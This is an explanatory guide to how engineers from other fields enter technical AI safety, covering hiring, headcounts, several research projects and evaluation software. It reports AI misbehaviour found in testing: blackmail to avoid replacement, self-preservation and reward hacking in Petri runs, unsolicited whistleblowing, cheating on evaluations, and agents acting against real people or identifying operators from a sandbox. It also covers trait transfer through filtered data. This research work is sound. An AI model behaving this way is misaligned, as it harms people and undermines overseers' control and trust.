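# How engineers from other fields enter technical AI safety

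## The field, its jobs and its newcomers

Technical AI safety is the research and engineering that aims to make advanced AI systems reliable, controllable and safe. AI policy, which deals with laws and institutions, is a separate line of work. Most technical safety research is now empirical: people run experiments on existing AI models, above all the large language models behind chatbots, and write a lot of software to do it. A smaller theoretical branch proves theorems and reasons about systems that do not exist yet. Engineers mostly join the empirical side, because theory has few jobs for people who carry out research rather than lead it, as 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* points out. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice.)

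The empirical work comes in five main kinds:

- Evaluation is the building and running of repeatable tests of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network.
- Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained model.
- Work on training methods tries to produce models that pursue what their developers and users intend, a goal known as alignment.
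- Safeguards are the layers around a model in use, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that watch what the model does.
- Security protects models from theft, tampering and hijacking.

The boundaries of technical AI safety are unclear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) records what more than 100 contributors could agree on, and it includes deliberate misuse such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers only work against "large unintended negative effects", which excludes misuse. An engineer who builds filters against bioweapon requests is therefore within the first scope but mostly outside the second. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Catherine Olsson, then a research engineer at Google Brain, said that AI safety was not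 one field but a community of people who like to use the phrase.

### The community that was there first

That community was small. Modern alignment research grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Many researchers still publish first on LessWrong, the web forum of the rationalist movement (people who try to reason better and were interested in AI early), or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment for a living can join the Alignment Forum only if existing members trust their posts.

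The money came largely from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation or a career does the most good. Its best-known funder in this area, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the article criticizing this circle. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study of the same circle, treats it as a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, held together by forums, career advising, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

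Most academics kept their distance from AI safety until recently. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that they wrote the subject off as "very fringe". People in the field shared offices, houses and sometimes partners, mostly around San Francisco and in London. This puts newcomers at a practical disadvantage. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for his research team Dovetail, said that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than checking a stranger.

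"Outside" means having a background in software, machine learning, security or a computational science, but no history on the forums, no membership of an effective-altruist group and no friends at the organisations that hire. The term implies nothing about skill or how seriously someone takes the risks. The separation between insiders and outsiders has also weakened. Safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

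### Research engineers, and the calls of 2018 and 2021

Three job titles are common in technical AI safety. A software engineer on a safety team builds tools, interfaces and data systems, and may not need to know machine learning. A research engineer builds and runs the software and experiments that research depends on, and often helps design them. Research engineers must be able to turn the mathematics in a paper into working code. A research scientist chooses the research questions and interprets the results. 80,000 Hours draws a similar line between research leads, who propose projects and set direction, and contributors, who carry the projects out. The vast majority of leads have a PhD. They program less than contributors but need more research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth the time.

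80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), an early call for recruits, already distinguished between the two kinds of engineer. Olsson, who had left a PhD in computational neuroscience for her engineering job, created the guide for people who wanted to follow her. According to the guide, a good software engineer could enter the field quickly, and anyone able to pass a Google software-engineering interview might already qualify for the jobs that needed no machine learning. For the other jobs, it prescribed at least 200 hours of practice implementing and debugging well-known algorithms. Candidates did not need to do new research or, at that stage, focus on safety.

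The guide's case study was Daniel Ziegler, who in January 2018 had strong software skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning. He and a housemate spent about six full-time weeks studying deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, on the advice of Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team. They read 20 to 30 papers and wrote their own versions of a handful of the main algorithms, spending two to ten days on each. They tested each one on easy problems first, then looked for bugs as the problems got harder. Ziegler then interviewed with the team and joined it. This is only one person's experience, and the head of the team he wanted to join had told him what to study.

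Three years later, Andy Jones (2021) made the stronger claim in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of engineers was what limited safety work at Anthropic, the AI company where he worked. He attributed this to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, safety researchers could mostly only predict what might go wrong. Now they could run experiments on a real, though weak, system, and those experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, which few people in the field knew how to handle.

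Jones offered a test that people still cite. If you could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library with a few weeks' work, the safety teams wanted to interview you. 80,000 Hours reports that Google DeepMind's rough test for research engineers was whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

Jones also argued that the line between researcher and engineer was disappearing, because once a prototype needs serious engineering, a researcher can't just sketch an idea and hand it to someone else to build. He pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs call each other over a network.

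The post was a recruitment notice, so its claims call for some caution. The jobs were never open to just anyone who could code. When a reader asked how there could be a shortage if effective-altruist meetups were full of programmers, Jones replied that he wanted "very, very good" engineers. Many of those programmers also lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

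Hiring discussions now use a different vocabulary, which sorts people by what they contribute rather than by job title. It comes from yams, Carson Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, who interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and others on behalf of MATS. (The first author writes under a pseudonym.)

Iterators run experiments on an agenda that already exists. They are good at quickly trying something, reading the result and working out what to try next. Connectors start new agendas, because they can link a theory of what might go wrong to experiments that would show it. Amplifiers have enough technical background to be useful researchers but contribute most as managers, project leads and communicators. The types are loose, and experienced people move between them.

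In 2024 nearly every safety organisation wanted iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies had backlogs of experiments to run. Groups of fewer than ten people also wanted iterators but had little use for connectors, because most existed to pursue one founder's vision. When an interviewer asked whether an organisation could use another "big ideas" person, the answer was that the ideas "would have to be really good". Only organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most, because their founders could no longer manage everyone themselves.

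This was encouraging for an engineer from another field. According to yams and colleagues, almost all iterators had proved themselves elsewhere before they came to safety, often as fast-working engineers, though a recruit from the general market could still need six months or more of study. Amplifiers could arrive with little exposure to the field. Connectors were nearly impossible to hire from outside, because the only good training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it.

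In late 2025 John Teichman did 23 further interviews for MATS. Organisations still preferred iterators, but demand for amplifiers was growing, and a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. This is a problem for engineers coming from industry, because iterator is the easiest type for them to become and the first that AI agents replace.

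Much of what Olsson and Jones wrote is now dated, for related reasons. Ziegler's syllabus suited an OpenAI that was focused on reinforcement learning, while most empirical safety work today concerns language models. Jones's test is somewhat less useful now that, as MATS found, teams are moving towards coding agents that build entire features on their own. Judgment about code still matters a lot, because senior engineers notice when an agent's design is bad, whereas juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite the result. Engineers are also no longer the main shortage. Technical organisations told Teichman they lack senior people who can supervise others.

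The boundary that Jones saw dissolving has also reappeared at frontier AI companies (the ones that train the most capable models). MATS describes research roles there, which try out new safety ideas, as separate from implementation roles, which put those ideas into products without damaging the products' other functions.

Both sets of interviews are impressions gathered by MATS, which is an interested party because it trains and places the people in question. Nobody has checked the forecasts either. A reader who asked how well the 2024 report had held up was told that MATS had not formally assessed it. The three types are a useful vocabulary, but the predictions about demand deserve less weight.

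### How many people work in the field

The latest full count available is that of Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, against 300 and 100 in 2022. (A full-time equivalent is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers count as one.)

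He searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations, 68 of them still active, with 620 full-time equivalents between them. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year. If that rate held, the full-time equivalent total would have reached about 750 by September 2026.

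The number could be too high or too low. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also counts 15 people at OpenAI, while Arb Research gives 17 names there as only a sample. One commenter objected that McAleese had counted staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which misses many academics and most of China. McAleese largely agreed.

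The definition of a safety researcher affects the count more than any of these slips. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on the routine adjustment of models' behaviour through training, mostly inside AI companies. Counting them all as safety researchers might nearly double the size of the field. By any count, the field is small compared with the AI industry. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that everyone focused on safety at such companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

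The field is also small relative to the number of people trying to enter it. Junior jobs are few, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that research fellowships, which are fixed periods of supervised research for newcomers, will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

Some people outside the field also have relevant skills but have not been recruited. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for machine-learning researchers among 3.3 million employees of 403 consulting firms by scoring LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models. Their central estimate was 1,121 people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. That is more than McAleese's estimate for the whole technical field, but it is fragile. In validation, the scoring method wrongly accepted about 7% of unqualified profiles, which across three million people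 would mean over 200,000 false hits, so the final figure depends heavily on statistical correction. The same method found only nine machine-learning researchers at Anthropic.

The practical test by Schons and colleagues is better evidence. In summer 2025 they gave eight firms three days to implement a method for making a trained model forget chosen information, and to fit it into an existing evaluation codebase. Five of the eight earned at least a conditional recommendation for safety work, and three of those scored above 90%. These were the keenest eight of 97 firms approached, so the pass rate is weak evidence about consultancies in general. AI agents failed the same task, but they ran on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both long since superseded. Even the highly competent firms preferred to have an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, decide what the work was for.

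## Alignment projects in which most of the work is engineering

Much of the effort in empirical alignment research goes into writing software, and four projects from 2025 and 2026 show how much that software varies. Three came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which newcomers spend four months on a research question with a mentor. They are a library for tracing a model's internal computations, a tool that audits models automatically, and an experiment on how one model's habits pass to another. The fourth, a set of machine-checked proofs about ordinary open-source code, is strictly speaking security work, but it is the clearest case of an AI agent doing most of the work.

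### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to investigate which internal steps led a model to a particular output. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had a method for this by early 2025. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, then wrote a library that runs it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic announced the release in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

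The library produces an attribution graph. The graph's nodes include the words of the prompt and the candidate next words. The nodes between these are the model's features, internal signals that often correspond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas. The edges show how strongly each node raises or lowers another's value.

The features are hard to find because a single number inside a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations. The method replaces some of the model's layers with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a layer's output while keeping only a few units active at a time, and these units are the features. For Google's Gemma model, the fellows could use transcoders that the GemmaScope project had already trained.

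The library runs the prompt and records which features become active. It freezes the attention pattern (how much each word draws on each earlier one) and a few other nonlinear steps, which leaves only linear ones. The direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is then a simple product:

effect of s on t = a(s) × w(s,t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s,t) sums all the linear paths from s to t. One backward pass from t gives the weights for every source. Transcoders never match the model perfectly, so the graph includes the difference as separate error nodes.

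Even a short prompt can activate thousands of features, producing a graph with far more edges than anyone could read. The library prunes the graph by estimating each node's total influence on the answer, direct and indirect, and dropping the nodes and edges that contribute least. The user sets the cut-off, and a strict one gives a readable graph that may leave out something important.

The graph is a hypothesis, because it describes a version of the model in which transcoders replace some layers. Researchers test it by changing feature values in the real model. Suppose the prompt is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. A researcher can switch off the Texas features and turn on the California ones. If the answer changes to Sacramento, that is good evidence for the path. If the answer is still Austin, the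 graph is missing something.

Anthropic used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2b (about two billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1b (about one billion). Both models are tiny by current standards, and the graphs only partially reveal their reasoning steps. The announcement includes no score because the product was a tool, which is better judged by whether other people used and extended it. By August 2025, the web interface also supported the larger Qwen3 4B and let users intervene on features directly, according to Johnny Lin, who leads Neuronpedia, the site that hosts the interface (Lin, 2025, in *The Residual Stream*).

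Building the library required people who could work in someone else's model code, fit large matrices in a GPU's memory and follow the linear algebra. Decode Research built the interface as a separate job, and a good web engineer could have done much of that work without knowing how to train a transcoder.

### Petri

Researchers use Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released in October 2025, to find out how a model behaves in situations that nobody has tested yet. Doing this by hand is slow. To find out whether models blackmail people to avoid replacement, for example, a researcher has to invent a company, write its emails, build fake tools, run the model, read the transcripts and add up the results. Petri automates nearly all of these steps.

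The researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-English description of the situation to explore. For each seed, an auditor model makes a plan and starts a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor can set the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before any conversation), send messages as a user, and invent tools and their results. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. When the conversation ends, a third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy. Many seeds run in parallel, and the researcher reads the worst transcripts.

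The first runs tested 14 frontier models on 111 seed instructions about deception, sycophancy, encouraging a user's delusions, cooperation with harmful requests, self-preservation, power-seeking and reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task but not its purpose). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest overall scores for misaligned behaviour, at about 0.15, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two others scored above 0.4. There is some reason to doubt the ranking, because Anthropic was grading its own model with its own tool. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its score harder to compare.

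In a more informative follow-up on whistleblowing, researchers gave models routine tasks as agents inside fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report it to outsiders. The researchers then removed one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the instruction to act independently lowered whistleblowing scores the most, with GPT-5's falling from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Some models even tried to report companies for harmless "wrongdoing", such as putting sugar in candy, which suggests that they were following a familiar story pattern more than weighing the harm.

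Petri has lasted longer than most research code. According to Anthropic, it has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target so users can change one without changing the other. An add-on, Dish, runs the target with its real system prompt and surrounding software, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic has handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that no AI company controls the tool.

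Most of this work is ordinary software engineering: running many conversations at once, keeping their histories correct when the auditor rolls one back, supporting several companies' APIs, and designing components that other people can replace. The less ordinary parts are writing instructions for the judge and reading enough transcripts to know when its scores are wrong.

### Subliminal learning

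Companies often train one model on text that another has written. The subliminal-learning project asked whether the second model can pick up a trait of the first from text that has nothing to do with that trait. The experiment needs surprisingly little code. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the pipeline of the original 2025 study by Alex Cloud and colleagues:

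1. Give a teacher model a system prompt that tells it to love, say, cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Throw away every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset.)
4. Ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count how often the answer contains "cat".

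The filter matters because a single stray word in the data would provide a mundane explanation for the result. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the teacher's output in the original number experiments.

The student model still picks up the trait from the teacher's numbers. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and found that the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after it, in the best of the settings that used the student's default system prompt. Anthropic reports that misalignment can pass between models in the same way, even when the training data is rigorously filtered. The effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, the trained network from which both start.

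Researchers still disagree about why subliminal learning happens. One hypothesis is that raising the probability of one token (a word or piece of a word) unavoidably raises the probability of unrelated tokens. These links would be specific to one set of weights, which would explain why the teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its internal activity that pushes its behaviour in one direction.

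The result also turned out to depend on details that many people would leave at their defaults. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r sets how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that for wolves the effect was absent at rank 2, peaked at rank 32 and had almost disappeared by rank 512. It was also absent when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with the default Qwen prompt scored 50.4% when tested with that prompt and 12.9% without it.

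They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA. That may be too dismissive. Another 2026 study, which *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites, also found the effect only under low-rank training, but took this as an explanation of how the effect works, not a reason to discount it. The original subliminal learning paper also reported the effect in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose procedure OpenAI does not disclose. LoRA is also very common, so even an effect confined to it could reach many models. The effect's fragility does make it a poor channel for an attacker, who would have to guess the student's training settings.

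The transfer may also extend beyond stated favourites. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the thing in question.

The project drew on skills in fast text generation, data cleaning, fine-tuning and careful bookkeeping. The code is short, but the experiments need many runs. Testing one animal under one system prompt at ten ranks, with six random seeds for each rank, requires 60 student models and 300,000 sampled answers.

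### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, in a form that a computer can check. It has always taken a lot of work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

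*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that avoids hand-written specifications by turning each fuzz harness into a theorem. Many open-source projects already have these harnesses, which are small test programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. The pipeline compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design, with extra checks that turn a memory error into a crash. It then combines that program with a formal model of the processor and of Linux processes, and generates the statement that the test always passes. A Claude agent writes a proof, and Rocq, an established proof checker, accepts or rejects it.

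Sometimes the statement is false because the library has a bug. The agent then patches the library and proves the new version. But it could cheat by patching the library until it does nothing and therefore can't crash. To discourage this, the designers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for audit.

Lim and colleagues report proofs for 239 harnesses, each showing that the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The agent also found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and are unlikely to be found by fuzzing. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A typical proof has 600,000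 lines, but people hardly need to read it because software checks it. They still have to trust the checker, the model of the hardware and operating system, and the theorem itself.

The new proofs are comparable to the seL4 proof in labour, but they establish less. The seL4 proof shows in general that a kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that one test program never crashes. They also leave out multithreading, dynamically linked code and faulty hardware.

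Lim and colleagues illustrate the gap between verifying a harness and verifying the library it exercises, using a toy library that reads data in chunks. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. A proof that the harness never crashes would be correct, but a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, which the library allows, runs 16 bytes past the end. They propose harnesses that cover every legal order of calls, which are much harder to verify. The example is convincing, though they have a stake in the argument because the alternative is their own.

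Fifteen people are credited on Anthropic's report, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The work involves skills that are unusual in AI safety: compilers, processor semantics, fuzzing, proof assistants, and enough experience with AI agents to foresee how one might game its reward. An engineer from systems security or programming languages would have more relevant experience than most machine-learning researchers.

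### Three uses for a software engineer

BlueDot, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety courses, describes three kinds of work that an experienced software engineer can do. The first is scaling up experiments that researchers have shown to work on a small sample. The second is building tools for researchers. BlueDot suggests replicating a researcher's paper first, to learn what makes the existing tools hard to use. The third is doing the research, for instance by checking whether a safety technique that works on one model works on another, or by repeating a published experiment with one variable changed. Inventing new training methods or leading a research direction requires far more machine learning expertise.

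The advice is for graduates of BlueDot's own course. Its author came from outside both engineering and AI safety and relied on practitioners. The list is sensible but includes no evidence about which kind of work matters most.

Scaling is the least familiar of the three to people outside the field, so here is an invented example. A researcher has a notebook that runs 1,000 prompts through an open-weight model on one GPU and counts the deceptive answers. Each prompt takes three seconds, so the run takes 50 minutes. The result looks interesting but the behaviour is rare, so the researcher wants to run a million prompts, which would take 35 days at the same speed.

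Eight GPUs cut the time for the million prompts to a little over four days, if the work divides evenly. Notebook code often sends one prompt at a time, which leaves each GPU idle for much of the run. BlueDot gives the example of raising GPU use from 30% to 90% through better batching and memory management. If speed rises in proportion, the run takes about a day and a half.

Then things break:

- A batch with several very long prompts runs out of memory and kills its worker. The notebook never had this problem because it handled one prompt at a time.
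- If one prompt in a thousand fails, the pilot loses one answer and the full run loses a thousand. Without automatic retries and a record of finished prompts, someone has to start again or guess what is missing.
- All eight workers start from the same random seed. If they also share a list of prompts, they produce eight copies of the same answers, and the sample is an eighth of the size it appears to be.
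- A worker saves an answer, crashes before marking it as done and does it again after the restart. Some answers now count twice.

The worst faults produce a wrong number that looks plausible. Suppose 1% of answers are deceptive, but deceptive answers are longer and half of them hit the time limit. The run finishes with a failure rate of only about half a percent, but the measured rate of deception is half the true rate. Retrying doesn't necessarily help, because each retry draws a fresh answer and only the short ones finish. To notice that the failures aren't random, the engineer has to look at which prompts failed as well as how many.

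Training on more GPUs can subtly change an experiment even when the code stays the same. If one GPU processes 16 examples per update, a dataset of 10,000 gives 625 updates. Eight GPUs with the same setting process 128 at a time and make about 78 updates. Subliminal learning is so sensitive to its settings that this difference could easily determine whether the effect appears. The standard precaution is to run the original 1,000 examples through the new system and find out why any result differs before paying for the run on a million.

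### Whether ideas are the real bottleneck

Some people will object that alignment is short of good ideas, while competent engineering is easy to buy, especially now that coding agents write much of the code. The evidence from the four projects is mixed.

Subliminal learning supports the objection. A capable engineer could have built the pipeline in days from existing components, but nobody had thought to test whether lists of numbers could carry a preference from one model to another. Interpreting the finding still depended on engineering, since it took a large and tedious sweep over ranks and prompts to show how narrow the effect is in open models.

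In both circuit tracing and Petri, the contribution was to make an idea work reliably for outside users. The idea of tracing circuits was already published when Hanna and Piotrowski started, but few outsiders could use it without a working library. (Anthropic's fellowship page also credits fellows with introducing the method, but the 2025 announcement describes only the open-source release as their project.) Having one model test another is not a deep idea either, and Anthropic had used auditing agents before it released Petri. The fellowship also separates proposing ideas from carrying them out, since mentors pitch projects and fellows choose among them and shape them.

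The objection applies only to the work that follows the verification project. People have wanted proofs about everyday software for decades, but writing them took too much labour. Lim and colleagues argue that, now that an agent supplies the labour, the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue much the same in *The proof is in the spec*, though they write for a company that sells verification. But deciding what to prove about a library mostly means reading its code and documentation to work out which calls are legal in which order. Good engineers already do this, and Lim and colleagues have published harnesses for 29 libraries that still need proofs.

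## Evaluation software and open-source contribution

Outsiders can work on the harnesses that Lim and colleagues published only if they know proof assistants. Evaluation software suits far more engineers. Much of it is built on Inspect, a free Python framework for testing AI models that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released in May 2024. UK AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that also maintains Petri. A companion project, Inspect Evals, collects ready-made tests. In 2025 it was a good place for engineers from other fields to make a first contribution, but it no longer accepts code from outsiders.

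### How an Inspect evaluation works

A test in UK AISI's *Inspect* has three basic parts. The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading). The solver produces an answer to each input, and the scorer compares that answer with the target. For SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the solver calls the model under test once, and the scorer then calls a model to judge whether the answer agrees with the target. The whole program takes fewer than 20 lines.

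Tests of agents are more complex. In one of the guide's examples, the model has to find a string of text, the "flag", hidden on a Linux machine. The solver is an agent, a loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. It can use a shell and Python, and it gets three attempts and at most 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag.

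Commands from a model are untrusted code, so they run in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a Docker container. Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. If the model issues a command to list the files in a folder, for example, Inspect sends it into the container, collects the output and adds it to the conversation.

Inspect also logs the run, and the engineer can read the log sample by sample in a browser. Newcomers tend to underrate the log. Somebody has to read the transcripts because a pass rate doesn't show why an agent got its score. An agent that scores zero may be incapable, or its container may lack a program that the task requires. Full marks may be the result of cheating. According to UK AISI's *Blog*, the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026.

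Small choices elsewhere also move the score:

- A scorer that compares text exactly will mark "3+2x" wrong when the target is "2x+3". The guide's solution is to ask a model whether the two expressions are equivalent.
- A scorer that looks for the target anywhere in the answer has the opposite fault. If the target is "7", then "17" passes.
- In the guide's model-graded example, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names a different grader.
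- An agent that hits the message limit counts as a failure even if it was nearly finished. In 2026 UK AISI showed that raising the caps on agents' computing changes their measured capability.

### The Engineering Playbook

Running one test on a laptop is easy. Running hundreds of agents at once, some of them trying to break into things, takes a lot of infrastructure. In June 2026 the institute published a guide to its own, which UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides into five layers:

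- Evaluate is the testing framework, which has to give reproducible results that people can compare across model providers.
- Isolate is the set of sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It gives the organisation an audit trail and control over costs.
- Run is the platform a researcher works from: the machine, the data, the computing power and a route to a deployed application.
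- Scale is the use of supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models.

Only the first layer deals mainly with questions specific to AI, such as what to ask a model and how to grade the reply. An engineer from a bank or a cloud company would recognise most of the rest. Connect is close to an API gateway, a server that checks, records and limits calls to outside services. Run is what an internal platform team provides. The institute points out that people rarely document this work and each new team builds it from scratch, so it is easily duplicated. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, another evaluation organisation, built its cloud platform on top of Inspect. Both examples come from the institute's own announcement, which is unlikely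 to include dissatisfied users.

Isolation is the layer where ordinary engineering experience helps most but is also most likely to mislead. Engineers have run untrusted programs safely for decades, but they usually know roughly what the program needs. With an agent, nobody can predict which tools it will use or how well it will use them. The institute's sandboxing protocol therefore rates isolation on three axes: tooling (what the model can call and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can break out of its machine) and network (which outside systems it can reach). Plugins are available for Docker Compose, which suits simple set-ups; Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers; and Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

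Two cases from 2026 show why the axes are separate. In one cyber exercise, UK AISI ran its agents in virtual machines, which protected its other systems, but left internet access on to match the conditions a human attacker would have. Some agents then took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In an April test, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the institute's name, despite countermeasures, and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

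### How Inspect Evals trained volunteers

JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, invited anyone to contribute to Inspect Evals when it launched in November 2024 (*Announcing Inspect Evals*). The idea was that organisations were all writing private versions of the same benchmarks, with no outside review, and could share the work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers, then at the London organisation Arcadia Impact, turned volunteers into contributors.

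Cohorts lasted five weeks, with one technical project manager for every 5 to 10 engineers. Each volunteer rewrote an evaluation from a published paper to run in Inspect. After a week of onboarding, volunteers wrote a design plan covering the evaluation's scope, method, scoring and verification. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any coding began, then reviewed a draft pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's code on part of the data. The final pull request included a report of results.

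The main check was whether a frontier model's score on the new version was within 5% of the score in the original paper. It often wasn't, usually because the paper had left out a setting such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The volunteer then had to find the cause. Volunteers were supposed to run the full dataset where they could, but many used a random subset to save money, with a ceiling of $100 or 10 to 20% of the data. If an agent failed every task, the volunteer had to read the logs and rule out a broken tool.

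This is good training, and close to what evaluation engineers are paid to do. At least one volunteer, an engineer with 20 years' experience, became a paid contractor on the project within about six months. But Abbas and colleagues don't report how many volunteers finished or what they did next, so there is no way to judge how well the cohorts work as a route into the field.

They conclude that the cohorts increased contributions while maintaining quality. In a funding request from autumn 2025, however, Arcadia Impact reported detailed feedback from eight users at UK AISI and its US counterpart. Some did not trust the implementations and repeated the quality checks themselves. They had encountered crashes, badly configured tools and models that gamed the scoring unnoticed. Arcadia also expected to have only about two thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer pull requests and bug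 reports on time. Because it was seeking funding, it had an incentive to stress the shortage, but it probably did not invent complaints about its own product.

### Comparing two models

After porting a benchmark, a volunteer has a score and may be tempted to rank models by it. If model A gets 70% on a benchmark of 400 questions and model B gets 66%, is A better?

Abbas and colleagues use two methods, and the simpler one treats the scores as unrelated. The standard error of a score measures how far it would typically stray if the 400 questions were a fresh random draw. For a proportion p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives:

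SE(A) = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.0229

SE(B) = √(0.66 × 0.34 / 400) ≈ 0.0237

SE(unpaired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) ≈ 0.0330

95% interval = 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0330 ≈ 0.04 ± 0.065

The difference is 4 points, give or take 6.5. The interval runs from −2.5 to 10.5 and includes zero, so B could easily be as good as A.

But both models answered the same questions, and that is useful information. Suppose both were right on 252 questions and both wrong on 108. A alone was right on 28 and B alone on 12. Give each question a difference d: +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was, and 0 otherwise. Then:

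mean of d = (28 − 12) / 400 = 0.04

SD of d = √(40/400 − 0.04²) ≈ 0.314

SE(paired) = 0.314 / √400 ≈ 0.0157

95% interval = 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0157 ≈ 0.04 ± 0.031

With the same data, the paired interval runs from about 0.9 to 7.1 points, so A is probably better. This interval is narrower because the models mostly got the same questions right and the same ones wrong, and comparing them question by question cancels out that shared difficulty. The unpaired formula is right only if one model's success on a question is unrelated to the other's. The models would then disagree on about 174 of the 400 questions, but they disagreed on 40.

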